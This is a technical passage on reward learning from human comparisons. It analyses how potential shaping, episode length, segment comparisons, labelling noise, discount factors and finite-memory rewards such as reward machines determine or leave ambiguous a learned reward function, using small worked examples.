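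A Markov reward can still be hard to learn from. Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that potential shaping keeps the original reward, so learning can remain exponentially slow when rewards arrive late. The redistribution they consider optimal is in general not Markov, so restricting the class to Markov rewards may exclude the version of the reward that an agent with memory would learn from most easily.

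Suppose someone builds a third route to M, through a new state C. The labeller has never seen the steps from the start to C and from C to M, so their rewards are arbitrary under either assumption, and the agent cannot know whether to take the new route. If the reward is Markov, the agent still knows which exit to choose once it reaches M. With a history-dependent reward, the rewards for the two exits are also arbitrary when the agent arrives through C.

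Even a small change can produce new transitions. If the action that used to lead to A now sometimes leads to B, that combination of state, action and next state did not occur before, so its reward is unconstrained even though both states did occur.

Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards agree on all preferences between distributions of trajectories from a given state exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and a positive scale factor. Rewards that differ only by shaping therefore rank policies the same way however the transition probabilities change, as long as the agent stays within transitions it could reach before the change.

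Data on behaviour can be less robust than trajectory comparisons when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent moving right is equally likely to land on the square to its right or on either of the two squares diagonally to its right. They construct two rewards that have the same average for every move on this floor but are opposites once the floor is dry. An expert on the slippery floor would behave identically under both. Trajectory comparisons would separate them, because the labeller sees where the agent landed each time and the rewards differ by more than shaping.

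The discount factor has to stay the same, though. In the example, a potential of −40 at A changes the reward for going to A from 2 to −38 and the reward for the next step from 1 to 41. Without discounting, they still add up to 3. If a developer trains an agent on this reward with γ = 0.9, the two steps are worth −38 + 36.9 = −1.1, and the agent goes to B, where the corresponding steps are worth 0. Under the original reward, the two steps through A would have been worth 2.9. Skalse and Abate show that the problem remains even when the two discount factors are very close, because a larger potential can always make up for a smaller difference.

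### Restricting the inputs further

A reward of the form $R(s, a, s')$ can depend on the next state. Many researchers use a narrower form, $R(s, a)$ or $R(s)$. In an appendix, Skalse and colleagues explain that restricting rewards to these forms can only reduce the ambiguity, and that for most environments it removes some potentials but not all.

Shaping adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which depends on the next state. To keep a reward in the form $R(s, a)$, the potential must have the same value at all the states that an action can lead to. Every potential meets this condition when transitions are deterministic, because each action leads to only one state, but random transitions rule out some potentials. If the example is changed so that the agent has a single action at the start and a coin flip decides between A and B, the first step has one reward instead of two, and the potential must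 be equal at A and B. This leaves five rewards, three free directions and the same two contrasts. The step from A to M must now earn exactly 3 more than the step from B to M, which the wider form did not require.

Skalse and Abate reach a stricter conclusion for $R(s, a)$, that only constant potentials are allowed, because they require the formula to hold for every next state, including those that cannot follow the given state and action. Comparisons of possible trajectories never involve such transitions, so the larger set of potentials applies here.

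A remark by Skalse and Abate implies that, with rewards of this form and random transitions, comparisons leave less ambiguity than the policy of a Boltzmann-rational expert (one who chooses better actions more often, in the same way that the labeller chooses better trajectories). This is because the expert's policy also stays the same under shaping with the expected potential of the next state. The claim in the appendix by Skalse and colleagues that the two leave the same ambiguity therefore needs qualifying. In the version with the coin, adding 1 to the reward for the first step and subtracting 2 from the reward for the step from A to M doesn't change the expert's behaviour. But it lowers returns through A by 1 and raises returns through B by 1, which comparisons would reveal.

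A reward that depends only on the state where a step begins is narrower still. It cannot represent the labeller's preferences in the original example, because both exits leave from M and would have to earn the same reward. Skalse and colleagues note that adding auxiliary states can usually get around such limits, but that the data may not cover those states. In this example, one could add a separate state behind each exit, from which one last step ends the episode. The reward then has six values again, with four free directions, and the potential may differ between stages of the episode but not between the two states at the same stage. The comparisons therefore determine that A earns 3 more than B, and that the state behind exit x earns 2 more than the one behind exit y.

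*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the exact condition under which expert behaviour determines a reward on states up to an added constant. Every potential whose shaping term depends only on the current state must be constant. The staged example fails this condition because the potential can have a different value at each stage.

Restrictions on the reward can remove the potentials altogether. Drago and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each step. If there is a single objective and the compared trajectories differ in enough ways, the comparisons determine every weight. If the example had one feature for going to A and another for taking exit x, the weights would have to be 3 and 2. With a separate feature for each of the six transitions, the trajectories would not differ in enough ways, and the four free directions would return.

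Skalse and Abate caution that such a restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it and the learning algorithm always returns a reward that does. Comparisons may not show whether the designer chose the right features. If the designer had used a feature for the step from A to M instead of the step from the start to A, the fit would be just as good, but the learned reward would assign the whole 3 to the step from A to M.

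## How episode length, segments and labelling noise change the result

The previous section's result holds for a labeller who compares every complete trajectory with every other, regardless of where they start, and whose errors follow the Boltzmann formula. The trajectories must go on forever or reach a terminal state, and the person fitting the reward must know β and γ. Real data often differ in one of these respects, and the difference can add free directions to the class or remove them.

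### Episodes of a fixed length

Many training environments stop after a set number of steps, wherever the agent happens to be. The proof of Lemma B.3 then needs a small change. It swaps one way of reaching a state for another, but if one way takes two steps and the other takes four, different amounts of time remain, and the same continuation can't follow both. The swap still works for two beginnings of equal length. The potential may therefore depend on the step as well as the state. It equals $k$ at the start and zero after the last step, and two rewards that fit the same comparisons differ by

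$$\gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s).$$

If the reward itself may not depend on the step, this expression must have the same value whenever the transition can occur.

The smallest example has a single state and two actions, u and v, that both lead back to it. Action u earns −1 and v earns −2, there is no discounting, and every episode lasts three steps. Returns range from −3 to −6, and the comparisons determine only that u earns 1 more than v. A bonus of 3 per step changes the rewards to 2 and 1 and raises every return by 9, so it doesn't affect any comparison. A time-dependent potential can produce this bonus, with values of −9, −6, −3 and 0 from the start to the end of the episode, but a potential that depends only on the state can't, because with a single state it adds $\Phi(s) - \Phi(s) = 0$ at each step.

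The bonus changes the agent's best behaviour once episodes can end early. Suppose the developer adds a button that ends the episode with a reward of 0. Under the original reward, the agent should press it immediately, since every other step costs at least 1. With the bonus, it should never press it, because three steps of u earn 6. Both rewards fit the labeller's choices perfectly. If the labeller also compared episodes of different lengths, the choices would distinguish the two rewards, because one step of u is better than three by 2 under the original reward and worse by 4 with the bonus.

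With discounting, the same bonus can count as state shaping. If the loop runs forever at γ = 0.9, a constant potential of −30 adds $(0.9 - 1) \times (-30) = 3$ to every step. Skalse and colleagues mention that shaping with constant potentials remains possible even when the reward may depend only on the state. Time-dependent potentials are also unnecessary in the environment with A, B and M, because each state occurs at only one step. A bonus of 1 per step there is ordinary shaping, with a potential of −3 at the start, −2 at A and B, and −1 at M.

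*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a general result for fixed lengths, but for an expert's demonstrations rather than comparisons. When the reward can depend on the step, the expert's behaviour determines it up to terms of the form $\psi_t(s)$ minus the expected value of $\psi_{t+1}$ at the next state, where ψ is zero after the last step. For comparisons, the actual next state replaces the expectation. In the loop, such a reward has six numbers, one for each action at each of the three steps. The comparisons determine the gap between u and v at each step and leave the potential $\psi_t$ at each step undetermined.

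### When only the constant remains

A fixed episode length can also leave less of the reward function undetermined. Shaping the reward with a state potential $\Phi$ changes the return of a $T$-step episode by $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If episodes can end in different states, the final-state term varies between trajectories, and comparisons reveal it.

Suppose an agent starts in room P and must switch between rooms P and Q at every step. A potential of 1 at Q adds 1 to the reward for each walk from P to Q and subtracts 1 for each walk back. All episodes of the same length end in the same room, so comparing them cannot detect this change. If the agent can also stay in P, it may be in either room after two steps. Staying once and then walking to Q gains 1 from the potential, while staying twice gains nothing. Comparisons then rule out this potential and every other one except the bonus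 per step.

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) worked out which environments behave like the second version. They studied demonstrations by an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The probability that this expert produces a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return if transitions are deterministic, all episodes start in the same state and there is no discounting. The ratio of two such probabilities then gives the difference in return between the trajectories, as Boltzmann comparisons do. The rest of their argument uses only returns, so it also applies to comparisons.

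Each trajectory gives one linear equation, with one unknown for each state-action pair. The coefficients count how often the trajectory uses each pair. The data determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these counts has full rank. For the loop, the rows are (3, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 3), which have rank 2, full rank for its two unknowns. The environment with A, B and M has six unknowns, but its four rows have rank 3.

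Kim and colleagues also give a test that doesn't require listing the trajectories. They draw a graph whose nodes are the pairs of state and action, with an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. If every node can be reached from every other, long enough episodes determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no number above 1 divides the lengths of all its cycles. Walking back and forth between P and Q gives only cycles of even length, so that graph fails. An action that leads back to its own state creates a cycle of length 1, so any graph with such an action passes. "Long enough" means at least $2T_0$, where $T_0$ is a number of steps after which the agent could be at any node. Kim and colleagues suggest that neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze should let it stay where it is.

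*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, extends this to random transitions, again for demonstrations. If the reward may depend on the step, the expert's policy leaves one number undetermined for each state at each step before the end. If the reward must be the same at every step, the policy determines it up to a constant under two conditions. The agent must be able to be in any state just before the end, and its action sequences must produce as many linearly independent patterns of time spent in each state as there are states. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay in the starting state and can reach every other state within $d$ steps, episodes of $d + 1$ steps are enough. For the two rooms, this gives two steps, as in the calculation above.

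Their result assumes a known final payoff, and comparisons need the same assumption. If each final state could have its own unknown payoff, shaping the reward with any state potential and subtracting that potential from the final payoff would shift all returns by the same amount, leaving comparisons unchanged.

When transitions are random, demonstrations can fail to show a difference in reward that comparisons would reveal, as on the slippery floor in the previous section. Kim and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does. One state earns 10 more than all the others, but the expert acts at random, as it would if all states earned the same.

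### Several starting states

A labeller may compare only trajectories that share a starting state. Human feedback on language models often has this form, with two replies to one prompt. Because trajectories from different starting states are never compared, the potential can take a separate value at each starting state instead of a common $k$. Kim and colleagues likewise define two rewards as equivalent if their returns differ by a constant that can depend on the starting state.

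Suppose a delivery robot starts from one of two depots each day, and the labeller compares only routes from the same depot. The fitted reward can identify the best route from each. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the average potential over the starting states, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies. But the fitted reward might add 100 to the return of every route from the first depot, or subtract 100. If the company used it to decide which depot to close, the answer would depend on that arbitrary offset.

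One contrast between a route from one depot and a route from the other would remove this freedom. With $m$ starting states, $m - 1$ such contrasts are enough, provided they connect all the starts. Sometimes the Markov assumption makes these contrasts unnecessary. In the two rooms where the agent can stay put, comparisons of episodes from P determine the reward up to a bonus per step, which adds the same amount to the returns of equally long episodes from P and Q. The comparisons therefore also determine whether it is better to start in P or in Q.

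### Comparing segments

So far the labeller has compared complete trajectories. Christiano and colleagues showed people short clips, which can begin and end anywhere in a trajectory. Skalse and colleagues cover this case with segments of any length. They prove in Theorem 3.8 that Boltzmann comparisons of all possible segments determine a Markov reward completely, except on impossible transitions, so no shaping or constant is left undetermined.

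The proof compares a single step with an empty segment, which has one state and no steps. The empty segment has return zero, so the step's reward equals the log-odds of preferring the step, divided by β.

For the two rewards that no comparison of complete trajectories could separate in the first section, β = 1 gives these probabilities:

| Step | Original reward | Preferred to an empty segment | Shaped reward | Preferred to an empty segment |
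|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to A | 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A to M | 1 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B to M | 0 | 0.50 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Exit x | 2 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.99 |
| Exit y | 0 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.95 |

Comparing complete trajectories does not reveal shaping, because the potential has the same value at every starting state and is zero at every end state. Segments can begin and end anywhere, so comparing them reveals shaping. They can also begin in a state C that the agent never reaches, which determines the reward for a step from C to M that complete trajectories leave arbitrary.

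It is hard to imagine asking a person whether a step is better than nothing happening. Skalse and colleagues leave open what follows if segments have a minimum or maximum length, but some cases are easy to work out.

If every segment has exactly $n$ steps, with no discounting, and two rewards fit the same comparisons, the difference between them must add up to the same total on every segment. Sliding a segment forward by one step drops its first transition and adds a new one at the end. The total stays the same, so the difference on the dropped transition equals the difference on the new one. The difference between the two rewards therefore repeats every $n$ steps along any path. If the agent can stay in some state, the same argument shows that the difference on every transition it can reach from there equals the difference on staying. If the agent can also get from any state to any other,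 the two rewards can differ only by a constant bonus per step.

For the environment with A, B and M, the counts are as follows:

| What the labeller compares | Independent contrasts | Free directions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete trajectories (three steps) | 2 | 4 |
| Segments of two steps | 4 | 2 |
| Single steps | 5 | 1 |
| Single steps and empty segments | 6 | 0 |

Comparing two-step segments shows that going to A earns 2 more than going to B, and that the step from A to M earns 1 more than the step from B to M. Comparing complete trajectories revealed only the sum of these differences, 3. The segment comparisons still leave two constants undetermined, one added to the reward of both the first and last steps and the other added to the reward of the middle step.

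Comparing segments of different lengths reveals more about the reward function than comparing segments of equal length. Adding a step to the end of a segment changes its return by that step's reward, discounted by its position. A labeller who compares five-step segments with six-step segments therefore reveals the reward of every transition that can come sixth. The proof of Theorem 3.8 uses the special case of comparing an empty segment with a one-step segment, which reveals the reward of every possible transition because any of them can come first.

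If all clips have the same length, comparing them cannot determine a constant bonus per step. Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned reward to have zero mean, which sets this constant by convention. In a task where the agent can end the episode, that convention would influence whether it does. Clips that continue past the end of an episode would help determine the bonus, since the reward there is zero by definition.

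All of this assumes that the labeller scores a segment only by the rewards inside it. People may also consider how promising the situation looks at the end of the segment. Suppose the labeller adds to these rewards the best return still available at the end of the segment and subtracts the best return available at its beginning. In the example, the best available return is 5 at the start, 3 at A, 2 at B and 2 at M. The single-step scores are then 0 for going to A, −3 for going to B, 0 for both steps to M, 0 for exit x and −2 for exit y. This is the original reward shaped by the best available return. A method that relies on Theorem 3.8 would recover exactly these numbers as the reward. The best policy would still be right, but the reward for going to A would be off by 2.

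### The scale of the reward

If β is unknown, Boltzmann comparisons determine the contrasts only up to a positive factor. Odds of 7.4 to 1 in favour of AX over AY could mean a gap of 2 with β = 1, or a gap of 1 with a more reliable labeller, β = 2. The scale of the reward is then undetermined too.

This factor can change which policy is best only if someone combines the reward with another quantity. For example, if the developer subtracts an energy penalty of 1.5 for using exit x, that exit is still the better choice when the exit gap is 2, but not when it is 1.

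Many models leave β out. For a single objective, Drago and colleagues use a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the probability depends on the difference in utility, with no separate temperature, so a difference of 1 means one unit of log-odds. This fixes the scale, but the scale then depends on the labeller's reliability as much as on their values. Fitting the model to two people with identical values would give different rewards if one of them labelled more carefully.

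The method still works when the labeller can answer "equally good". Drago and colleagues recover Davidson's 1970 extension of the model, in which this answer is most likely when the two utilities are equal. When the labeller prefers one option, the odds depend on the difference in utility in the same way as before.

Errors that don't depend on the gap in return between two trajectories can't be used to estimate its size. If a labeller picks the worse trajectory 10 per cent of the time in every comparison, the Boltzmann formula would give a gap of about 2.2 for every pair. These gaps would be inconsistent. If AX is 2.2 above AY and AY is 2.2 above BY, AX should be 4.4 above BY, but the formula would give 2.2 for that pair too. Checking whether the gaps add up is therefore a partial test of the noise model.

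Lotteries can also show the size of gaps between returns, even if the labeller never errs. The labeller chooses between AY for certain and a gamble that gives AX with probability $p$ and BY otherwise. If AY, AX and BY have returns of 3, 5 and 0, the labeller is indifferent at $p = 0.6$. If the certain option is BX instead, the labeller is indifferent at $p = 0.4$. These probabilities determine the ratios between gaps but not the scale of the returns, since multiplying all returns by 10 would leave the probabilities unchanged. In Theorem 3.12, Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences between all lotteries over complete trajectories determine a Markov reward up to k-initial shaping, a positive factor and arbitrary rewards on unreachable transitions. The proof combines a classical theorem about utility with the link between returns and shaping that Skalse and Abate also establish.

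### Rankings without errors

Without lotteries, a labeller who never errs supplies only a ranking. By Theorem 3.11, k-initial shaping, positive scaling and changes on unreachable transitions all preserve the ranking of complete trajectories. Skalse and colleagues note that other changes also preserve it in some environments, so this list is incomplete, unlike the one in the theorem about lotteries.

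The example is one of them. The labeller ranks AX above AY, AY above BX, and BX above BY. Any Markov reward fits this ranking if the route gap is larger than the exit gap and both are positive. The true gaps are 3 and 2, but gaps of 100 and 1 would also fit, and rescaling can't turn one pair into the other.

Both rewards have the same best policy here because the agent controls everything that happens, but their best policies can differ when chance affects the outcome. Suppose the agent must choose between BX for certain and a coin flip between AY and BY. With the true gaps, BX is worth 2 and the coin flip is worth 1.5 on average. With gaps of 100 and 1, BX is worth 1 and the coin flip is worth 50 on average. Skalse and colleagues accordingly say that comparisons without noise may not be enough to compute a best policy.

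Theorem 3.10 bounds the changes to a reward function that preserve its ranking of segments. Positive scaling always preserves the ranking. Any change that preserves it must at least keep single transitions in the same order and keep zero rewards at zero (again leaving aside impossible transitions). Whether changes other than scaling preserve the ranking depends on the environment. If only one transition has a nonzero reward, and it can occur only once, a positive reward can be replaced by any other positive number. If the environment instead has a single state with two actions, and one action earns exactly $1 + \gamma$ times as much as the other, taking the better action once ties with taking the worse one twice. A reward that fits this tie must keep the same ratio, so only positive scaling preserves the ranking.

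Ties like this one suggest a more general way to infer the relative sizes of reward differences from a ranking. For example, the earlier loop with fixed-length episodes could have another action, w, that earns 1.7 more than v, while u earns 1 more than v. In three-step episodes, the labeller prefers two w's and a v to three u's, so w's advantage over v is more than 1.5 times u's. The labeller also prefers two u's and a v to one w and two v's, so the ratio is below 2. Ten-step episodes narrow the range to between 5/3 and 7/4. As episodes get longer, the range shrinks towards 1.7, even though the labeller never states a size or makes a mistake.

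This is the principle behind additive conjoint measurement, a theory of when a ranking of combinations determines numbers for their parts. It applies here if the value of a trajectory is the sum of contributions from its steps. Suppose the trajectories in the example had a range of possible exits. The labeller could look for an exit that, after B, is exactly as good as exit y after A. The difference in value between that exit and y must equal the route gap. Repeating the search from the new exit gives another that is better by the same amount, so the exits are evenly spaced in value, like marks on a ruler. A pair of routes with a smaller gap would put the marks closer together.

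For this to work, the options in one component must rank in the same order whatever the other components are. There must be enough options that a change in one component can offset a change in another, and no difference may be infinitely large compared with another. With only two components, the theory also needs a consistency condition on how trade-offs combine. The numbers are then unique up to a common positive factor and one constant per component. The constants correspond to moving a fixed amount of reward from one step to another, which shaping also does. Two routes and two exits are too few options, so the ranking yields only the inequality between the gaps. Any strict ranking of finitely many trajectories leaves the reward partly undetermined, because a small enough change to the reward will not reverse any preference.

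None of this applies if the reward may depend on the whole history. Each trajectory can then have any return, so any increasing transformation of the returns fits the ranking. For example, squaring 5, 3, 2 and 0 gives 25, 9, 4 and 0, and a history-dependent reward can produce these returns by giving the whole amount at the exit. A Markov reward can't, because exit x would have to be better than exit y by 16 after A but by 4 after B. A coin flip between AX and BY is worth less than AY under the original returns (2.5 against 3) but more under the squared returns (12.5 against 9). The earlier finding that all history-dependent rewards in a class agree on the best policy therefore relies on Boltzmann noise or lotteries to provide information about the size of return differences.

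### An unknown discount factor

So far we have treated γ, the discount factor in the return, as known. In the example with A, B and M, comparisons of complete trajectories can't reveal it, because different values of γ fit every choice equally well with different exit rewards. Suppose the labeller's contrasts are 3 between the routes and 2 between the exits. If γ is 1, exit x earns 2 more than exit y. If γ is 0.9, the exit's reward is multiplied by 0.81 in the return, so exit x must earn about 2.47 more.

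The loop is more informative because the same action can occur at different steps. If u replaces v at the first step of an episode of three v's, the contrast with the original episode is 1. If u replaces v at the second step instead, the contrast is γ. The ratio of the second contrast to the first is therefore the discount factor, provided the reward for u is the same at every step. If that reward may vary with the step or the history, any positive γ can fit the same contrasts, with the later rewards adjusted to compensate.

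Data from two known discount factors are more useful than data from one. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two experts with the same reward but different discount factors determines the reward up to a constant, provided their situations differ enough, in a sense the paper defines. Comparisons can be combined similarly. If a labeller who doesn't discount reports a route gap of 3, and another with the same reward and γ = 0.9 reports 2.9, then the step to M accounts for 1 of the gap and the first step for 2. Comparisons at a single discount factor could not separate the two.

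People may not discount by a constant factor per step. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting fits people better. In one form, a reward after $t$ steps counts for $1/(1+t)$ of its value. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising on the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step later are worth 30. At the start, buying the membership and exercising seems worthwhile, because the total is −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. After the purchase, exercise and its benefits are together worth −16 + 15 = −1, so going home, which is worth 0, looks better.

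A labeller who discounts like this would prefer the full episode in which the person buys the membership and exercises to the one in which the person buys it and goes home. If shown only the segments after the purchase, the same labeller would prefer the one in which the person goes home. No Markov reward with a constant γ can produce both preferences, because removing the first step, which the two episodes share, would leave their order unchanged.

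The earlier problem with changing the discount factor also arises when learning from demonstrations. Suppose the expert's discounting and the discounting later applied to the learned reward give the second step different weights relative to the first. Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment where episodes have a bounded length, for any true reward there is then another reward that explains the expert's behaviour equally well but leads to a different policy under the new discounting.

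## Rewards with finite memory

An agent's reward for entering an office may depend on whether it is carrying coffee. The agent's position does not show this, so the reward is not Markov, but the reward depends on only one yes-or-no fact about the history. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses this task as its running example. The agent earns 1 if it picks up coffee and takes it to the office without stepping on any decorations.

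A finite-memory reward has the form $R(s, u, a, s')$, where $u$ is a memory with finitely many values. The memory starts at a fixed value $u_0$, and an update rule δ changes it at every step:

$$u_{t+1} = \delta(u_t, s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

We call the pair $(s, u)$ the product state. Given the current product state and action, the probability of the next state does not depend on earlier events, and the next state determines the next memory value. Product states therefore form their own Markov decision process, in which $R$ is a Markov reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy over product states has the same expected return in this larger process as in the original environment. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives this as the reason standard algorithms such as Q-learning can be applied.

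The proof for Markov rewards then needs no change except that it splits trajectories at product states. Two rewards that use the same memory and fit the same comparisons differ by

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s', u') - \Phi(s, u),$$

where Φ equals $k$ at every starting product state and zero at terminal ones, and by arbitrary amounts on product transitions the agent can't reach. If the memory has only one value, these are the state potentials again. If it has a different value for every history, they are the history potentials.

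In the environment with A, B and M, one bit that records whether the agent came through A splits M into two product states. That makes five non-terminal product states and eight rewards, so there are five free directions and three contrasts, the same as with the full history. The bit also lets the bootstrapping algorithm store separate estimates for M after A and M after B. Without it, the algorithm could not learn to prefer A when all the reward came at the exit.

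### Windows and clocks

The simplest memory is a window of the last $k$ steps, including the current one. A window of 1 gives a Markov reward. Christiano and colleagues used a longer window of four observations for Atari games.

Take again the agent that makes ten successive choices between two actions and passes through the same ten states whatever it chooses. With a window of 2, the reward for a choice may also depend on the choice before it. The first choice then has one product state and each of the other nine has two, which makes 19. Every product state has two rewards and one potential, so there are 38 rewards, 19 free directions and 19 contrasts. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

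| Window | Step rewards | Free directions | Contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| 3 | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| 10 (full history) | 2,046 | 1,023 | 1,023 |

For a window of $k$, the number of contrasts is $2^{k-1}(12 - k) - 1$.

Ten of the contrasts give the effect of each choice on its own. A window of 2 adds nine more, one for each pair of neighbouring choices, which show how much the return from making both differs from the sum of their separate effects. For example, someone may enjoy a swim and a large lunch, but not one straight after the other. A window of 3 adds another 16, eight for pairs with one choice between them and eight for groups of three in a row. Half of the directions remain free in all three cases, but a longer window requires the comparisons to supply more contrasts.

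A clock is a memory that stores the current step number. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses rewards that depend on a clock, with a value between 0 and 1 for each state, action and step of a fixed-length episode. When the product state includes a clock, the last step leads to a terminal product state wherever the agent is, so the time-dependent potentials from the previous section become ordinary potentials. Adding a clock changes nothing for the agent with ten choices, because each state already shows the current step.

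A clock has finitely many values only if episodes have a maximum length or the clock repeats, like the days of the week.

### Reward machines and the patrol task

If the walk to the office is long, a window of recent steps no longer includes getting the coffee, and a clock never records it. Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed the reward machine for such tasks. A labelling function first gives each transition a label listing any events that occurred, such as "got coffee" or "broke a decoration". The machine is a finite automaton, a set of nodes joined by arrows, and the current node is the memory value. Each label moves the machine along an arrow, possibly back to the same node, and the machine emits a reward. In the simple version, the reward is a number that depends on the node and the label. In the general version, each node has its own Markov reward function, which can include a penalty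 for using a lot of force.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) illustrates this with a patrol task. The agent must visit the four rooms of a 16-cell grid in the order A, B, C, D. It moves in the four compass directions and occasionally slips into a neighbouring cell. The reward machine has four nodes, one for each room that can be next. If the agent spends three steps in A, then enters B and C, the labels are AAABC, and the machine changes node at the first A, at B and at C. Suppose it gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent completes a round by reaching D, and 0 otherwise.

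Stepping from C into D then earns 1 if D is the next room in the order, and 0 if the agent skipped B. No Markov reward can make this distinction, and neither can a reward that depends on a fixed window of recent steps, because the agent may stay in a room for any number of steps before moving on.

There are 64 pairs of cell and node, but at most 48 of them are reachable product states. Entering the next room advances the machine, so the agent is never in the room that is next, which rules out four cells at each node. Each reachable state has its own potential, so a cell in room A can have one potential when B is next and another when D is next.

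Toro Icarte and colleagues use potentials over the nodes to speed up learning. They treat the machine as a small decision process in which the agent can make any event happen in one step, compute the best discounted return $v(u)$ from each node, and set $\Phi(s, u) = -v(u)$. For the coffee task at γ = 0.9, $v$ is 0.9 before the agent has coffee and 1 afterwards. The rewards become:

| Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
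|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens, no coffee yet | 0 | 0.09 |
| Picks up coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing happens, carrying coffee | 0 | 0.10 |
| Delivers coffee | 1 | 2 |
| Breaks a decoration, no coffee yet | 0 | 0.9 |
| Breaks a decoration, carrying coffee | 0 | 1 |

Shaping rewards the agent for breaking a decoration, which ends the episode. Toro Icarte and colleagues note this side effect and explain that they can't avoid it by giving good and bad endings different potentials, because shaping requires the same potential at every terminal state. Delivering the coffee is still the best policy, since shaping raises every return by 0.9. Even an agent that stands still forever gets 0.09 per step, which adds up to 0.9 after discounting. Comparisons of complete trajectories therefore can't show whether breaking a decoration gives a reward of 0 or 0.9, even though the person fitting the reward knows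 the machine.

In their experiments, this shaping helped most of the methods in grid worlds but did not help in environments with continuous states.

Reward machines can express loops, conditions and tasks whose parts may come in any order. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, however, they cannot express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has visited a state. This holds if the count can grow without limit, but when episodes last at most 100 steps, a machine with 101 nodes can keep count.

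### When two histories can share a memory value

Suppose comparisons have determined the return of every complete trajectory up to a constant. How much memory does a reward need to produce these returns? We first consider the case without discounting. If two histories $h$ and $h'$ have the same length and end in the same state, the same continuations can follow both.

If the two histories have the same memory value, every continuation earns the same reward after $h$ as after $h'$. The rewards collected earlier may differ, but they cancel when one subtracts the returns of two trajectories that begin alike. For every pair of continuations ξ and ξ′, therefore,

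$$G(h\,\xi) - G(h\,\xi') = G(h'\,\xi) - G(h'\,\xi').$$

A single pair of continuations that violates this equation proves that $h$ and $h'$ need different memory values.

The equation is also sufficient. We put two histories in the same group if they have the same length, end in the same state and satisfy the equation for all pairs of continuations. To use the groups as product states, we need an update rule and a reward.

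If we extend two histories in the same group by the same action and next state, the extended histories also share a group. Any continuation of the extended histories, with the extra step placed in front, is a continuation of the original ones, so the extended histories satisfy the equation too. The current group, the action and the next state therefore determine the next group, which gives the update rule.

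For the reward, choose one reference continuation $\rho_c$ for each group $c$. If a step leads from a history $h$ in group $c$ to a longer history $h^+$ in group $c^+$, set

$$r = G(h^+ \rho_{c^+}) - G(h\,\rho_c).$$

Both terms are returns of trajectories that begin with $h$, so their difference is the same for every history in the group. Along a complete trajectory the terms cancel in pairs, and the rewards add up to the trajectory's return minus the return of the reference trajectory from the start. If all episodes start in the same state, these rewards reproduce every contrast. Choosing other reference continuations shapes the reward with a potential over the groups, which is exactly the freedom the comparisons leave.

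In the environment with A, B and M, two histories end in M after two steps. Exit x is better than exit y by 2 after both A (5 − 3) and B (2 − 0), so the two histories can share a memory value. If every reference continuation leaves by exit y, and the one from the start goes through B, the construction gives a Markov reward of 3 for going to A, 2 for exit x and 0 for everything else. If BX had a return of 4 instead of 2, the exit gap would be 4 after B but still 2 after A, so M would need two memory values.

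A reward can also seem to need more memory than it does. The variant that gives all the reward at the exit (5 and 3 after A, 2 and 0 after B) needs two memory values at M as written. But the two exit rewards differ by 2 after both A and B, so one memory value is enough after shaping.

This problem is well known in work on weighted automata. *Tropical Modeling of Weighted Transducer Algorithms on Graphs* (2018) describes a standard procedure, weight pushing, that uses a computed potential to move weight to earlier transitions. *Pushing for weighted tree automata* (2017) finds the smallest automaton by pushing the weights and then merging the states that have become equivalent. In the variant, both exits after A have a 3 in common. Pushing would move it to an earlier step, and the two sets of exit rewards would then match.

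Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, asks how much memory a person's preferences over consumption plans require. Haskell merges two histories that end in the same physical state if the person is indifferent between them whenever the same future plan follows both, and if they stay equivalent after any next step added to both. Under the paper's axioms, this gives the smallest memory needed to evaluate plans recursively.

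Indifference is a stricter requirement than equal differences. Someone who values AX at 5 and BX at 2 is not indifferent between the two routes followed by exit x, so Haskell's criterion would treat the routes as distinct. The memory would then have to distinguish running totals, as do the enlarged states that Arjona-Medina and colleagues used to move all reward to the end. With an additive reward, the memory does not need to store the total, because earlier steps have already given that reward.

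### What discounting adds

With a discount factor below 1, rewards that follow a history of $n$ steps carry an extra factor of $\gamma^n$ in the return. For histories of equal length the condition stays the same, and the constructed reward only has to be divided by $\gamma^n$. Histories of different lengths $n$ and $m$ can share a memory value if they end in the same state, allow the same continuations and satisfy

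$$\frac{G(h\,\xi) - G(h\,\xi')}{\gamma^n} = \frac{G(h'\,\xi) - G(h'\,\xi')}{\gamma^m}.$$

Suppose the agent can reach M in two steps, or in four by a detour, and the labeller's contrast between the exits is 2 either way. If the fitted model does not discount, one memory value is enough. If it uses γ = 0.9, the reward for exit x must exceed the reward for exit y by 2.47 after two steps and by 3.05 after four. The reward's memory must then track time, even though the labeller ignores it. The memory must also track time if the labeller discounts and the model doesn't, because the reward has to reproduce the labeller's discounting.

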